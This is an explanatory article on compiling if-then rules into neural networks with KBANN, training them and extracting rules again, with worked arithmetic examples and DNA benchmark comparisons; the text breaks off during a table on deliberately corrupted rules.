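# Compiling Logical Rules into Neural Networks and Extracting Them Again

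## Logical rules, network units and the compile-train-extract cycle

Compiling rules into a neural network means choosing the network's connections and weights so that, before any training, it gives the same answers as a set of if-then rules. Rule extraction produces if-then rules that describe how a trained network behaves. Around 1990, several research groups began to combine the two. They compiled roughly correct rules into a network, trained it in the ordinary way, and then extracted what they hoped would be better rules. One of the main systems that does this is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin.

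The work answered a practical difficulty. Experts can often state rules for a classification task, and machine-learning researchers call such a rule set a domain theory. But a domain theory is rarely complete or fully correct. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, add that a thorough one may run to thousands of interacting rules, which makes it slow to use and hard to change, since nobody can foresee everything that will follow from altering one rule. Classified examples can show where the rules go wrong. Learning from examples alone has its own weaknesses, though: rare cases may hardly appear in the data, and which features matter can depend on context. (That paper money burns, they remark, may be relevant only when a bank is on fire.)

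Neural networks learned from examples at least as well as other methods, but people could not understand what they had learned. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compared a trained network to the note on his last theorem in which Pierre de Fermat announced a wonderful proof without giving it.

### Propositional rules

A small invented domain theory for predicting ice on a road will serve as the example here:

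- icy ← wet, freezing, not salted
- wet ← rain
- wet ← snowmelt

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". Each rule has its consequent, or conclusion, to the left of the arrow and its antecedents, the conditions that must hold, to the right. The notation expresses "or" by giving two rules the same consequent, so either rain or snowmelt is enough to conclude "wet". "Wet" is also an intermediate conclusion, because another rule uses it as an antecedent.

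These rules are propositional, meaning that every condition and conclusion is a true-or-false statement about one road on one night. A rule with variables, such as "any road that runs below a wet road is wet", stands for all its instances at once and is much harder to compile.

If the road crew's log has no entry for tonight, then strictly nobody knows whether the condition "not salted" is true. Rule systems of this kind usually adopt negation as failure, the convention that "not salted" counts as true whenever "salted" cannot be derived from the available facts and rules. The convention suits a network well because a unit has no separate state for "unknown". Towell and Shavlik set up their networks so that a unit stays near zero whenever the rules do not support its conclusion, and a value near zero has the same effect on later units whether the statement is false or merely unsupported.

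### How one unit computes AND, OR or NOT

A unit in these networks receives activations, numbers between 0 and 1, from other units. It multiplies each by the weight of its link, adds the products and subtracts a bias:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … − θ

Here aⱼ is the activation of the j-th sending unit, wⱼ the weight on its link and θ the bias. The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, then squeezes the outcome into the range from 0 to 1:

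activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

The activation is close to 1 when the weighted sum is well above the bias and close to 0 when it is well below. The bias therefore acts as a soft threshold, and moving it changes which logical function the unit computes. The table uses weights of size 4, the value Towell and Shavlik commonly used, and inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

| Function | Weights | Bias | Net input when it should be on | Net input when it should be off |
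|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 or −6 |
| A or B | 4, 4 | 2 | 2 or 6 | −2 |
| not A | −4 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

A net input of 2 gives an activation of 0.88 and a net input of −2 gives 0.12, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. AND and OR have the same weights and differ only in the bias. With more inputs, the bias can also be set between the values for AND and OR. For example, a unit with three links of weight 4 and a bias of 6 turns on when at least two of its inputs are on. A single unit cannot compute some functions, such as "exactly one of A and B", because no single threshold on a weighted sum separates the true cases from the false ones. Such functions need hidden units between the inputs and the output, and a rule set's intermediate conclusions are natural candidates for these units.

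The road example needs one OR unit for "wet" and one unit for "icy" with weights 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of 6. On a rainy, freezing night with no salt, "wet" reaches 0.88 and "icy" reaches 0.82. On the same night without rain or snowmelt, "wet" falls to 0.12 and "icy" to 0.18. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network gives the same answers as the rules, although small errors at one level carry over into the next.

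The correspondence between logic and networks is half a century older than KBANN. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and so treated its firing as a proposition. They drew small nets for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B" and showed how to combine them into larger nets that meet a given specification. One of their examples reproduces the illusion that a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold when contact lasts longer. Their list does not include "not A" by itself. Their cells had positive thresholds and could not fire without excitation, so none of their nets could represent a formula that is true when all its parts are false. A logistic unit can represent such a formula because its bias may be negative, as in the last row of the table.

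McCulloch and Pitts assumed that the structure of a net is fixed. They knew that learning alters real nerve nets, so they replaced such a net with an equivalent imaginary one whose connections and thresholds stay the same. The later work differs from theirs by training the network. In a footnote, Towell and Shavlik credited the translation of rules into networks to McCulloch and Pitts and to the logician Stephen Kleene, and claimed as original only the idea of training the resulting networks.

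### Training by backpropagation

The training method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described as repeatedly adjusting weights to shrink the gap between a network's actual and desired outputs. For each example, the algorithm runs the network forward, measures the error at the output, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Hidden units have no desired value, so the algorithm passes error back to them from the units they feed, in proportion to the connecting weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, calls this assigning "blame". Backpropagation depends on the smooth curve of the sigmoid, because a hard step has zero slope almost everywhere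 and so gives no direction in which to move the weights.

Suppose an observer reports ice on a salted road after rain in freezing weather. The compiled network gives "icy" an activation of only 0.08. A common measure of error is the cross-entropy, −[t ln a + (1 − t) ln(1 − a)], where a is the unit's activation and t is its target, here 1. The slope of this error with respect to the unit's net input is a − t, or −0.92. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves the weight from "salted" from −4 to −3.91, the weight from "freezing" from 4 to 4.09, the weight from "wet" from 4 to 4.08 and the bias from 6 to 5.91. Part of the error also propagates back to the "wet" unit, where the weight from "rain" rises to about 4.04.

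A person correcting the rules would probably have deleted "not salted" or added an exception to it. Backpropagation instead adjusted every parameter that contributed to the wrong answer, but by too little to change any classification. After many such steps, the network may classify much better, but its weights can no longer be read as a rule in any obvious way.

### The compile-train-extract cycle

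Extraction is the attempt to recover a rule from those altered weights, and it completes the cycle. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, set out the whole scheme as three stages, which he called insertion, refinement and extraction, and attached a question to each:

1. **Compile.** How can symbolic knowledge take a form on which numerical optimization can work? In KBANN, statements become units and the dependencies between them become heavily weighted links, with extra links of almost no weight for features that the rules fail to mention. Another family of systems compiles a rule set so that one pass through the network carries out one step of inference.
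2. **Train.** How can the symbolic knowledge guide the refinement? The compiled rules already do part of this by fixing where training starts, which inputs carry weight at the outset and which intermediate concepts are available.
3. **Extract.** How can one obtain a small, readable version of the trained network without losing much accuracy?

The stages can be used separately. Someone who only wants a good classifier can compile the rules and train the network without extracting rules afterward. Someone with an ordinary network that wasn't built from rules can still try to extract rules from it.

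Poor rules can also be improved without a network, by a program that edits them directly. Such programs already existed, and one of them, EITHER, revised propositional rules until they fitted the training examples. Shavlik argued that on real-world problems a search through continuous weights works better than a search through combinations of discrete rules, perhaps because a concept that is complex in one representation can be simple in the other. His evidence was that rules extracted from KBANN's networks had done better than rules that symbolic programs had revised directly. He conceded that these results might be specific to the problems tested, and the argument for using a network does rest on experiments, since there is no purely logical reason to prefer the longer route.

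It also depends on the extraction stage, which Craven explains is hard for several reasons. A typical network has hundreds or thousands of weights. The effect of one input often depends on the values of others, so inputs cannot be understood one at a time. Hidden units that develop during training may not represent anything a person would name, since a meaningful concept may be spread over many units and each unit may contribute to many concepts. A compiled network starts out without this last problem because each of its hidden units has a label from the rules, such as "wet", but the label may no longer fit after training.

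Researchers have approached extraction in two ways. Decompositional extraction derives rules from the network's internal parameters, usually by working out when each unit turns on and then combining the results. Pedagogical extraction looks for rules that reproduce the network's outputs on a set of inputs, without examining its parameters. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) surveys 132 extraction methods, nearly half of them pedagogical. Pedagogical methods can in principle work on any trained classifier, while a decompositional method works only on the type of model it was designed for.

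### Accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility

Extracted rules can be judged by their accuracy or their fidelity, and the two can differ. Accuracy is the share of new examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. The table shows ten invented roads and the predictions of a network and two rule sets for each.

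| Road | Truth | Network | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | icy | icy | icy | icy |
| 2 | icy | icy | icy | icy |
| 3 | icy | clear | clear | icy |
| 4 | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| 5 | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| 6 | clear | icy | icy | clear |
| 7 | icy | icy | icy | icy |
| 8 | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| 9 | icy | clear | clear | icy |
| 10 | clear | clear | clear | icy |

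The network is right on seven of the ten roads. Rule set A gives the same answer as the network on every road, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 70%. Rule set B is right on nine roads but matches the network on only six, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 60%. A driver would want rule set B, but an engineer who has to find out why the network missed the ice on roads 3 and 9 needs rule set A, because only rule set A reproduces those mistakes.

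When a network and the rules extracted from it are both accurate, the rules can have a high fidelity score even if they reproduce few of the network's errors. If each is right on 95% of cases, both are right on at least 90%, so they agree at least that often, even if they never make an error on the same case. On one DNA classification task, Towell and Shavlik reported that the rules from their preferred extraction method matched the network on 93% of training examples. The rules matched it on 95% of the examples it classified correctly, but on only 31% of those it got wrong.

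Comprehensibility, or how easily a person can inspect and understand the rules, has no comparable formula. Towell and Shavlik called it ill-defined and instead counted rules and antecedents, then read individual rules to see whether they made sense. The counts depend heavily on the rule language. "At least five of these ten conditions" can be written as one rule, but a language that allows only plain conjunctions needs 252 rules to express it, with the same accuracy and fidelity.

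Robert Andrews and colleagues proposed a fourth criterion, consistency, in 1995. It means the extracted rules should stay much the same under reasonable changes in training, such as using a different subset of the data. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* lists consistency beside the other three criteria.

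## How KBANN turns rules into a network

The user gives KBANN a propositional domain theory and a list of the features that describe each example. KBANN turns final conclusions into output units, intermediate conclusions into hidden units and observable facts into input units. Towell and Shavlik divide the translation into seven steps. The first two reproduce the rules, and the rest prepare the network to learn what the rules leave out.

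A small change to the road example lets it illustrate all seven. Suppose that snow wets the road only during a thaw:

- icy ← wet, freezing, not salted
- wet ← rain
- wet ← snow, thaw

### The seven steps

1. Rewriting. Where a conclusion has more than one rule, KBANN gives every rule with several antecedents an intermediate term of its own. Here "wet ← snow, thaw" becomes "wet ← meltwater" and "meltwater ← snow, thaw". The rule "wet ← rain" has a single antecedent and stays as it is.
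2. Mapping. KBANN creates the units and the seven links that the rewritten rules call for, and sets their weights and biases.
3. Numbering. Each unit gets a level, which is the length of the longest path from it down to an input. "Meltwater" is at level 1, "wet" at level 2 and "icy" at level 3.
4. Adding hidden units. This step is optional, and the user has to say how many units to add and at which levels. Suppose the user adds one at level 1.
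5. Adding inputs. An expert may think that some feature matters although no rule mentions it. Bridges tend to freeze early, so the user adds "bridge".
6. Adding links. KBANN links every unit at one level to every unit at the next, giving each new link a weight of zero. The road network gains eleven such links.
7. Perturbing. KBANN adds a small random number to every weight and bias. The numbers are too small to change any answer, but without them two hidden units added at the same level would receive identical corrections and remain copies of each other.

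Towell and Shavlik found that linking only neighboring levels worked slightly better than several alternatives, but it restricts what the road network can learn. Every path from "bridge" to "icy" runs through "wet". The network could therefore learn that bridges ice over sooner only by distorting the meaning of "wet", unless the user had also added a hidden unit at level 2.

Users can protect a rule from such distortion by marking it as definitional. KBANN then adds no extra links to the rule's conclusion and keeps the rule's weights fixed during training.

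### Why alternative rules need separate units

Towell and Shavlik explain the rewriting step with a conclusion Y that follows from either of two rules, one with antecedents 1, 2 and 3 and the other with antecedents 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose all seven had direct links of weight 4 to Y. Antecedents 1, 2 and 3 together would send 12, so the bias would have to be below 12 for their rule to work. But then any three of the seven would turn Y on. For example, antecedents 1, 3, 4 and 7 would send 16, even though they satisfy neither rule.

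Unequal weights do not solve the problem. For both rules to work, the weights from 1, 2 and 3 must add up to more than the bias, and so must the weights from 4, 5, 6 and 7. All seven therefore add up to more than twice the bias. If the same seven are split into one group of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and another of 3, 6 and 7, the weights in at least one group must add up to more than the bias. That group will activate Y without containing a complete rule, whatever the individual weights are.

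Rewriting gives each rule its own AND unit and makes Y an OR of the two. It also adds a level, which matters once small errors accumulate.

### The weights and biases

KBANN uses one number, w, for all the links that come from rules. A unit for a conjunction receives a weight of w from each positive antecedent and −w from each negated one. With P positive antecedents, its bias is

θ = (P − ½)w

When the rule holds, the P positive antecedents contribute a total of Pw and the negated ones contribute nothing. If exactly one condition fails, positive or negated, the total drops to (P − 1)w. The bias is halfway between these totals. A unit for a disjunction has weights of w and a bias of w/2.

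The rule "A if B, C, D and not E" has three positive antecedents, so with w = 4 the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10.

| Situation | Weighted sum | Net input | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| D false, the other conditions hold | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| E true, the other conditions hold | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| D false and E true | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |

KBANN also accepts rules that require at least N conditions from a list, and gives them a bias of (N − ½)w. For example, one of the DNA rules in Towell and Shavlik's tests requires at least six of ten positions to hold either of two bases. If the value of a true-or-false feature is unknown, KBANN sets its input unit's activation to 0.5. When D is unknown and the other conditions are satisfied, the net input to A is 0, so its activation is also 0.5.

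### How small errors build up

These calculations assume inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but with w = 4 a conclusion that feeds another rule may be as low as 0.88 when true and as high as 0.12 when false.

An AND unit with many antecedents can be off even when all of them are true. If it has five antecedents, each a true conclusion with an activation of 0.881, the weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.881 = 17.6 and the bias is 4.5 × 4 = 18. The net input is therefore −0.4 and the activation is 0.41. An OR unit can make the opposite error and turn on when all its disjuncts are false. With five false disjuncts at 0.119, the weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.119 = 2.4 and the bias is 2, so the activation is 0.59.

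Let e be the error of each incoming conclusion, here 0.119. An AND unit with n such antecedents, all true, has a net input of w(½ − ne). An OR unit with n false disjuncts has a net input of w(ne − ½). Both give the wrong answer once n exceeds 1/(2e), which is 4.2 when w = 4, so they work with four such inputs but fail with five.

The errors grow with depth. Suppose every rule joins just two conclusions from the level below, and everything is true. The units at level 1, which read exact inputs, reach 0.88. Those at level 2 reach 0.74, and those at level 3 reach 0.48, which a cut-off at 0.5 would count as false.

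Real rule sets often avoid this problem because antecedents that are plain inputs add no error, and a rule that misses two of its conditions has an activation of 0.002 instead of 0.12. Towell and Shavlik chose a weight of 4 because it worked well in their experiments. In their article, they argue informally that the translation is correct, assuming that links carry signals near 0 or 1, and leave the full proofs to Towell's dissertation.

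The next table shows that a larger w fixes the five-antecedent rule. Its last column gives the weight w times the slope of the sigmoid at a unit whose rule just holds. Backpropagation multiplies an error by this factor when it passes the error back through one rule link and into that unit.

| w | True conclusion | AND of five such conclusions | Most antecedents before the AND fails | Factor on error passed back |
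|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 74 | 0.07 |

A larger w makes the network follow the rules more accurately but hinders learning. As w grows, the units saturate: their activations lie so close to 0 or 1 that the sigmoid is almost flat. At w = 8, a weight one level below the output receives a third of the correction it would get at w = 4 and starts out twice as large, so a wrong rule takes much longer to undo. Even at w = 4, compiled networks start out with confident answers, which makes them awkward to train.

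Making the sigmoid steeper changes the network's answers in the same way as multiplying all weights and biases by the same factor. When Towell and Shavlik extracted rules, they had finished the main training and were adjusting only the biases. They made the curve at least five times as steep so that the units behaved almost like on-off switches. CILP, a later system, instead calculates a sufficient weight from the size of the rule set. *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) gives the formulas.

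Larger weights do not help when the inputs are inexact. For an ordered feature such as size, KBANN gives the observed value an activation of 1 and halves the activation with each step away from it, because the boundaries between neighboring sizes are not sharp. Suppose the sizes are bread box, car, bus and house. The rule "smaller than a bus" becomes a unit with weights of −w from "bus" and "house" and a bias of −w/2. For a car, "bus" has an activation of 0.5 and "house" 0.25. With w = 4, the net input is 2 − 3 = −1 and the unit's activation is 0.27, so the unit is false even though a car is smaller than a bus. With w = 8, the activation falls to 0.12. Towell and Shavlik had implemented ordered features, but they mostly tested features with unordered or true-or-false values.

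### What the rule language leaves out

KBANN's rules cannot contain variables or cycles. A cycle arises when a conclusion depends on itself, directly or through other rules. Adding "wet ← icy, thaw" to the road rules would create one, since "icy" already depends on "wet". Towell and Shavlik excluded cycles to keep training simple, although methods for training networks with loops already existed. Variables were a more serious obstacle because the researchers knew of no suitable way to bind them to objects inside a network. The rule language also cannot express that one antecedent matters more than another, or that a rule is only fairly reliable. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, counts KBANN among the first methods to derive a network's architecture from logical clauses, and notes that more recent systems have removed many of its restrictions.

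A rule set without intermediate conclusions gives a network without hidden units, unless some conclusion has several rules with more than one antecedent each. Towell and Shavlik point out that a network without hidden units can learn no more than a perceptron, a single layer of threshold units. The function "exactly one of A and B" is an example of the exception. It has two rules, "A and not B" and "B and not A", and KBANN's rewriting step gives each its own hidden unit, so the network computes the function correctly.

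A missing rule is harder to correct than a missing antecedent. Training can use the zero-weight links to add antecedents to existing rules, but a new rule needs its own unit, and KBANN adds no units during training. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik describe a small theory with two rules for a conclusion b. They added a third rule for b to the target concept but not to the network. Even after training on every possible example, the network could not fully learn when the final conclusion was true.

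Their program TopGen replaces the user's guess in step 4 with a search. It trains the KBANN network, counts the false positives and false negatives associated with each unit, and adds units where the counts suggest something is missing. For example, if an OR unit is off too often, TopGen gives it a new child with links to all the inputs, in effect proposing another rule. A successor, REGENT, searches more widely by recombining and mutating a population of networks.

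### Fu's system

Li-Min Fu, at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, worked on a similar idea at about the same time. Fu's *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, which dates from about 1988 and went online in 2013, starts from expert systems that attach a numerical strength to every rule. Each rule becomes a connection, and its strength becomes the weight. Fu replaced AND with multiplication and OR with addition to make the calculation differentiable, so that backpropagation could adjust the strengths. KBANN distinguishes AND from OR by changing only the bias.

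Fu tested the method on 50 rules for diagnosing jaundice. In each of ten runs, he added between one and ten wrong rules made up by a medical expert and trained the network on twenty cases that the original rules diagnosed correctly. He then deleted any rule whose strength had fallen below a threshold. When he added ten wrong rules, the method removed eight and raised accuracy from 60% to 90%. Over all ten runs, average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 95.5%, and the method deleted none of the 50 correct rules. The experiment shows that backpropagation can find planted errors, but Fu measured accuracy on the training cases, so it doesn't show whether the repaired rules diagnose new patients better.

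Fu's method could change the strength of a rule or delete it, but could not create one. Creating rules would require extra connections from all the data to all the intermediate hypotheses, and from all the intermediate hypotheses to all the final ones, which Fu judged feasible only for small systems. KBANN adds very similar connections in its sixth step. Unlike KBANN, Fu's system could adjust only the rules, only the input data, or both during training, which could help determine whether a wrong diagnosis came from a bad rule or a bad observation.

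Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with a version Fu published in 1989. Fu's version handled disjunctions with non-differentiable units, so those layers needed a different learning procedure. Towell and Shavlik thought this tied the system to its own training method and kept it from benefiting from general advances in neural-network training. Mahoney and Mooney (1993), in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases*, kept Fu's idea of treating rule strengths as weights but addressed the problem of missing rules. Their system, Rapture, first adjusts the strengths by backpropagation. If some training examples remain misclassified, it deletes weak links and adds features that help distinguish the categories, then resumes training.

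## What KBANN achieved on DNA data

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN mainly on two problems in DNA analysis. Both treat DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for chemical units called nucleotides. The program receives a short piece of the string and must determine whether a certain kind of site lies at a fixed point in it. Laboratory experiments could also find such sites, but the Human Genome Project was expected to produce sequences faster than laboratories could study them. Michiel Noordewier of Rutgers University drew up the rules for both problems from the biological literature.

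### Promoters

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase binds. The dataset holds 53 promoters from the bacterium *E. coli* and 53 sequences that biologists believe contain no promoter. Each sequence is 57 nucleotides long. A promoter sequence starts 50 nucleotides before the point where the cell begins copying the gene and ends seven nucleotides into the gene. The network has 228 input units, four for each position, with one for each possible nucleotide (A, C, G or T).

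The domain theory has 14 rules. Two of them give its outline:

- promoter ← contact, conformation
- contact ← minus-35, minus-10

RNA polymerase touches the DNA in two regions, about 35 and 10 positions before the gene, and the helix must have a shape, or conformation, that lines these regions up. The other twelve rules give four alternative patterns each for "minus-35", "minus-10" and "conformation". One "minus-10" pattern is TATAAT, starting 13 positions before the gene. Every letter in a pattern has to match, and none of the 53 promoters satisfies the whole theory. The rules therefore reject all 106 sequences and classify half of them correctly.

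### Splice junctions

To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, cuts pieces called introns out of the copy, and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. A donor site is a boundary where an exon ends and an intron begins, and an acceptor site is one where an intron ends and an exon begins. The program takes 60 nucleotides as input and must classify the middle as a donor site, an acceptor site or neither.

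In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik collected 745 donors and 751 acceptors from primate genes. They took the "neither" examples from other parts of the same genes, which they thought more realistic than the usual random strings because real DNA is far from random. The full set has 3,190 sequences, about half of them "neither".

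The donor rule requires, in order, A or C, AG, the boundary, GT, A or G, and AGT. It also requires that no stop codon, a triplet that ends a protein, appears just before the boundary. The acceptor rule is similar but includes the six-of-ten condition mentioned earlier. These rules classify 61% of the examples correctly, mostly by labeling them "neither". They find 40% of the acceptors and only 3% of the donors.

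### KBANN against programs that learn only from examples

Because there were so few promoter sequences, the researchers used leave-one-out testing. They trained on 105 sequences, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 106. *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the error counts.

| Method | How it classifies | Errors in 106 | Error rate |
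|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | network compiled from the rules, then trained | 4 | 3.8% |
| Backpropagation | ordinary network with one hidden layer | 8 | 7.5% |
| O'Neill | filters that a biologist refined by hand | 12 | 11.3% |
| Nearest neighbor | compares with the three most similar training examples | 13 | 12.3% |
| ID3 | decision tree | 19 | 17.9% |

In their 1994 article, Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with four more methods: a perceptron; PEBLS, a refined form of nearest neighbor; Cobweb, which sorts examples into clusters; and a biologist's scoring matrix based on how often each nucleotide appears at each position. KBANN still did best. The developers of PEBLS had reported only four errors on the same sequences, as few as KBANN, but Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that result with their own version of the program.

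Towell and Shavlik also scored errors leniently in the 1994 article. Most of the programs' results depend on the order of the examples, so they ran these programs with eleven different orders and counted a sequence as an error only if the program got it wrong in at least six. A program that missed ten different sequences, each in four of the orders, would make 3.6 errors per run on average but would score zero. This scoring cut Cobweb's error count by more than half, but lowered the perceptron's by less than one error and most other programs' by one or two.

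For KBANN and backpropagation, the researchers also trained ten networks from different starting weights and averaged their outputs before classifying a sequence, an advantage that ID3 and nearest neighbor did not have. They left ID3's decision trees unpruned because they had found no sign of overfitting in their networks. These choices do not favor KBANN over backpropagation, but they may have widened the gap between the networks and the other methods.

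In the table, KBANN made four fewer errors than backpropagation on the promoter data, where each error is almost one percentage point. Suppose backpropagation missed the same four sequences as KBANN and four more. The two programs would then differ on only four sequences, and if neither were really better, KBANN would win all four one time in sixteen. Towell and Shavlik reported 99.5% confidence in most of their comparisons. But repeated runs on the same 106 sequences can only show that a result does not depend on the order of the examples or the starting weights, not that it would hold for other promoters.

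For splice junctions, the researchers used tenfold cross-validation on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, testing on each tenth after training on the other nine. The error rates below come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991), except for the last column, which combines them assuming that half the examples are "neither" and a quarter belong to each kind of site.

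| Method | Neither | Donor | Acceptor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Backpropagation | 5.3% | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| PEBLS | 6.9% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Perceptron | 4.0% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| ID3 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Cobweb | 11.8% | 15.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbor | 31.1% | 11.7% | 9.1% | 20.7% |

KBANN has the lowest combined error but is not the best method for any single category. It misclassifies about five fewer examples per 1,000 than backpropagation.

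### How the lead depends on the number of examples

Rules should help most when examples are scarce. To test this, Towell and Shavlik set aside a quarter of each dataset and trained KBANN and an ordinary network on larger and larger parts of the rest. With few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower on both problems. On promoters, KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. On splice junctions, KBANN needed about a third as many examples as the ordinary network to approach its final error rate.

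KBANN's lead shrank as the training sets grew. With the largest sets, KBANN was still about four points better on promoters but two points worse on splice junctions. Noordewier and colleagues had already seen this reversal. KBANN made less than half as many errors as the ordinary network with 100 or fewer examples, but with large training sets its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary network.

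The learning curves use plain average error rates. With 900 splice-junction training examples, KBANN's error rate on these curves is 1.2 points higher than the ordinary network's. KBANN did slightly better than the ordinary network in the tenfold comparison, which also trained on 900 examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute the difference to the lenient scoring.

They suggest two reasons for the weak result on splice junctions. One is that the theory is sparse and allows little more than perceptron-like learning. In the earlier version by Noordewier and colleagues, only 12 hidden units had trainable weights, and four of those were extra units that didn't come from any rule. The other is that the rules may keep the network close to the solution they encode when the data would support a different one. Mahoney and Mooney found a similar pattern with Rapture on soybean diseases, where the initial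 advantage from expert rules had disappeared by 150 examples.

### KBANN against programs that revise rules directly

Towell and Shavlik also compared KBANN with two other systems that use both rules and examples, EITHER and Labyrinth-k. EITHER edits the rules themselves. Labyrinth-k uses the rules to build a cluster hierarchy like one Cobweb might build from examples, then revises it with Cobweb's method. The comparison used the promoter data, with 26 sequences for testing and up to 80 for training, and averaged results over five random splits. The developers of EITHER and Labyrinth-k supplied the results for their own systems. KBANN's error rate was consistently at least five percentage points lower than theirs.

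A third rival was FOCL, which Pazzani and Kibler developed to learn rules with variables from both examples and prior knowledge. It could not use the promoter theory as it stood, because the theory put every example in the same class. After a slight modification, FOCL had an error rate of 14.2% with 80 training examples, against 7.5% for KBANN.

Some of KBANN's lead came from backpropagation, which also beat ID3 and Cobweb when none of them had any rules. To allow for this, Towell and Shavlik calculated what fraction of its underlying method's errors each system removed. By this measure too, KBANN gained more from the rules than EITHER or Labyrinth-k. However, Rapture appeared to do better than KBANN on promoters in Mahoney and Mooney's tests. They could not check whether the difference was significant because KBANN's results came from different splits of the data.

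The promoter theory is hard to repair by editing because its rules require complete matches. Donoho and Rendell (1995), in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, ran an EITHER-like program on 80 examples. The program effectively discarded all the rules for "minus-10" and "conformation", then added new rules for "minus-35" that used conditions from the discarded groups. A network can instead accept a partial match and give more weight to the nucleotides that predict best. Partial matches also make chemical sense because, according to Mahoney and Mooney, a promoter can work once enough hydrogen bonds form between the DNA and the protein, and these bonds can form in several places.

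In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega measured how well partial matching works without a neural network. He removed the conformation condition, which has weak biological support, and let every remaining pattern count as matched even when one or more of its letters were wrong.

| Letters that may be wrong in each pattern | Correct out of 106 | False positives | False negatives |
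|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory, with conformation | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 78 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 90 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 44 | 0 |

Allowing two wrong letters raises accuracy from 50% to 93.4%. In a KBANN network, this means lowering the bias of a six-letter pattern from 22 to 14 when w = 4. Ortega also tried all 388,800 ways of setting a separate requirement for each pattern. The best twelve settings each classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly, and the average accuracy across all settings was 76.5%.

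These figures are upper limits, since Ortega picked the best settings after seeing every answer. He therefore wrote a simple learner that used only training examples to choose how many wrong letters to allow. It reached 88.7% accuracy with 10 examples and 92.5% with 85. KBANN's accuracy with 80 examples was also 92.5% (an error rate of 7.5%). The test sets were not identical, but on this problem learning a single number seems to have worked about as well as training the whole network. Much of KBANN's success on promoters therefore came from starting with good rules that were just too strict.

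### Structure and starting weights

A compiled network differs from an ordinary one in its structure and its starting weights. Towell and Shavlik tried to separate the effects of these two differences on the promoter problem. First they copied KBANN's networks but replaced the weights and biases set by the rules with random values close to zero. These networks learned more slowly than the originals and made more errors on new sequences. They also did slightly worse than ordinary networks, although that difference was not statistically significant. Structure alone therefore does not explain why KBANN outperformed ordinary networks.

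The researchers could not find a direct way to test the starting weights, so they tested a related idea, that the rules help by identifying the relevant inputs. They took ordinary networks with one hidden layer and kept only the links from inputs that appear in the rules, about a quarter of the total. Then they restored the missing links at random, 5% at a time.

Networks with only the inputs named in the rules did worse than fully connected ones. They did better once 5% of the missing links were restored, and stayed ahead until about 80% were restored. They performed best at 15% but were still significantly worse than KBANN. Identifying the right inputs therefore explains part of KBANN's advantage. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the rest probably comes from combining structure with weights, because together these give the network ready-made intermediate concepts such as "minus-10". They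 inferred this by elimination, and neither experiment varied the two factors fully independently.

### Adding errors to the rules

Towell and Shavlik next damaged the promoter theory on purpose and measured how much damage it could take before an ordinary network did better.

| Added error | Effect on KBANN |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant antecedents | still better than an ordinary network with one added for every two originals |
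| Inverted antecedents ("A" becomes "not A", or the reverse) | worse than an ordinary network at 30% |
| Deleted rules | still better with up to 10% of the rules deleted |
| Added random rules | little effect |

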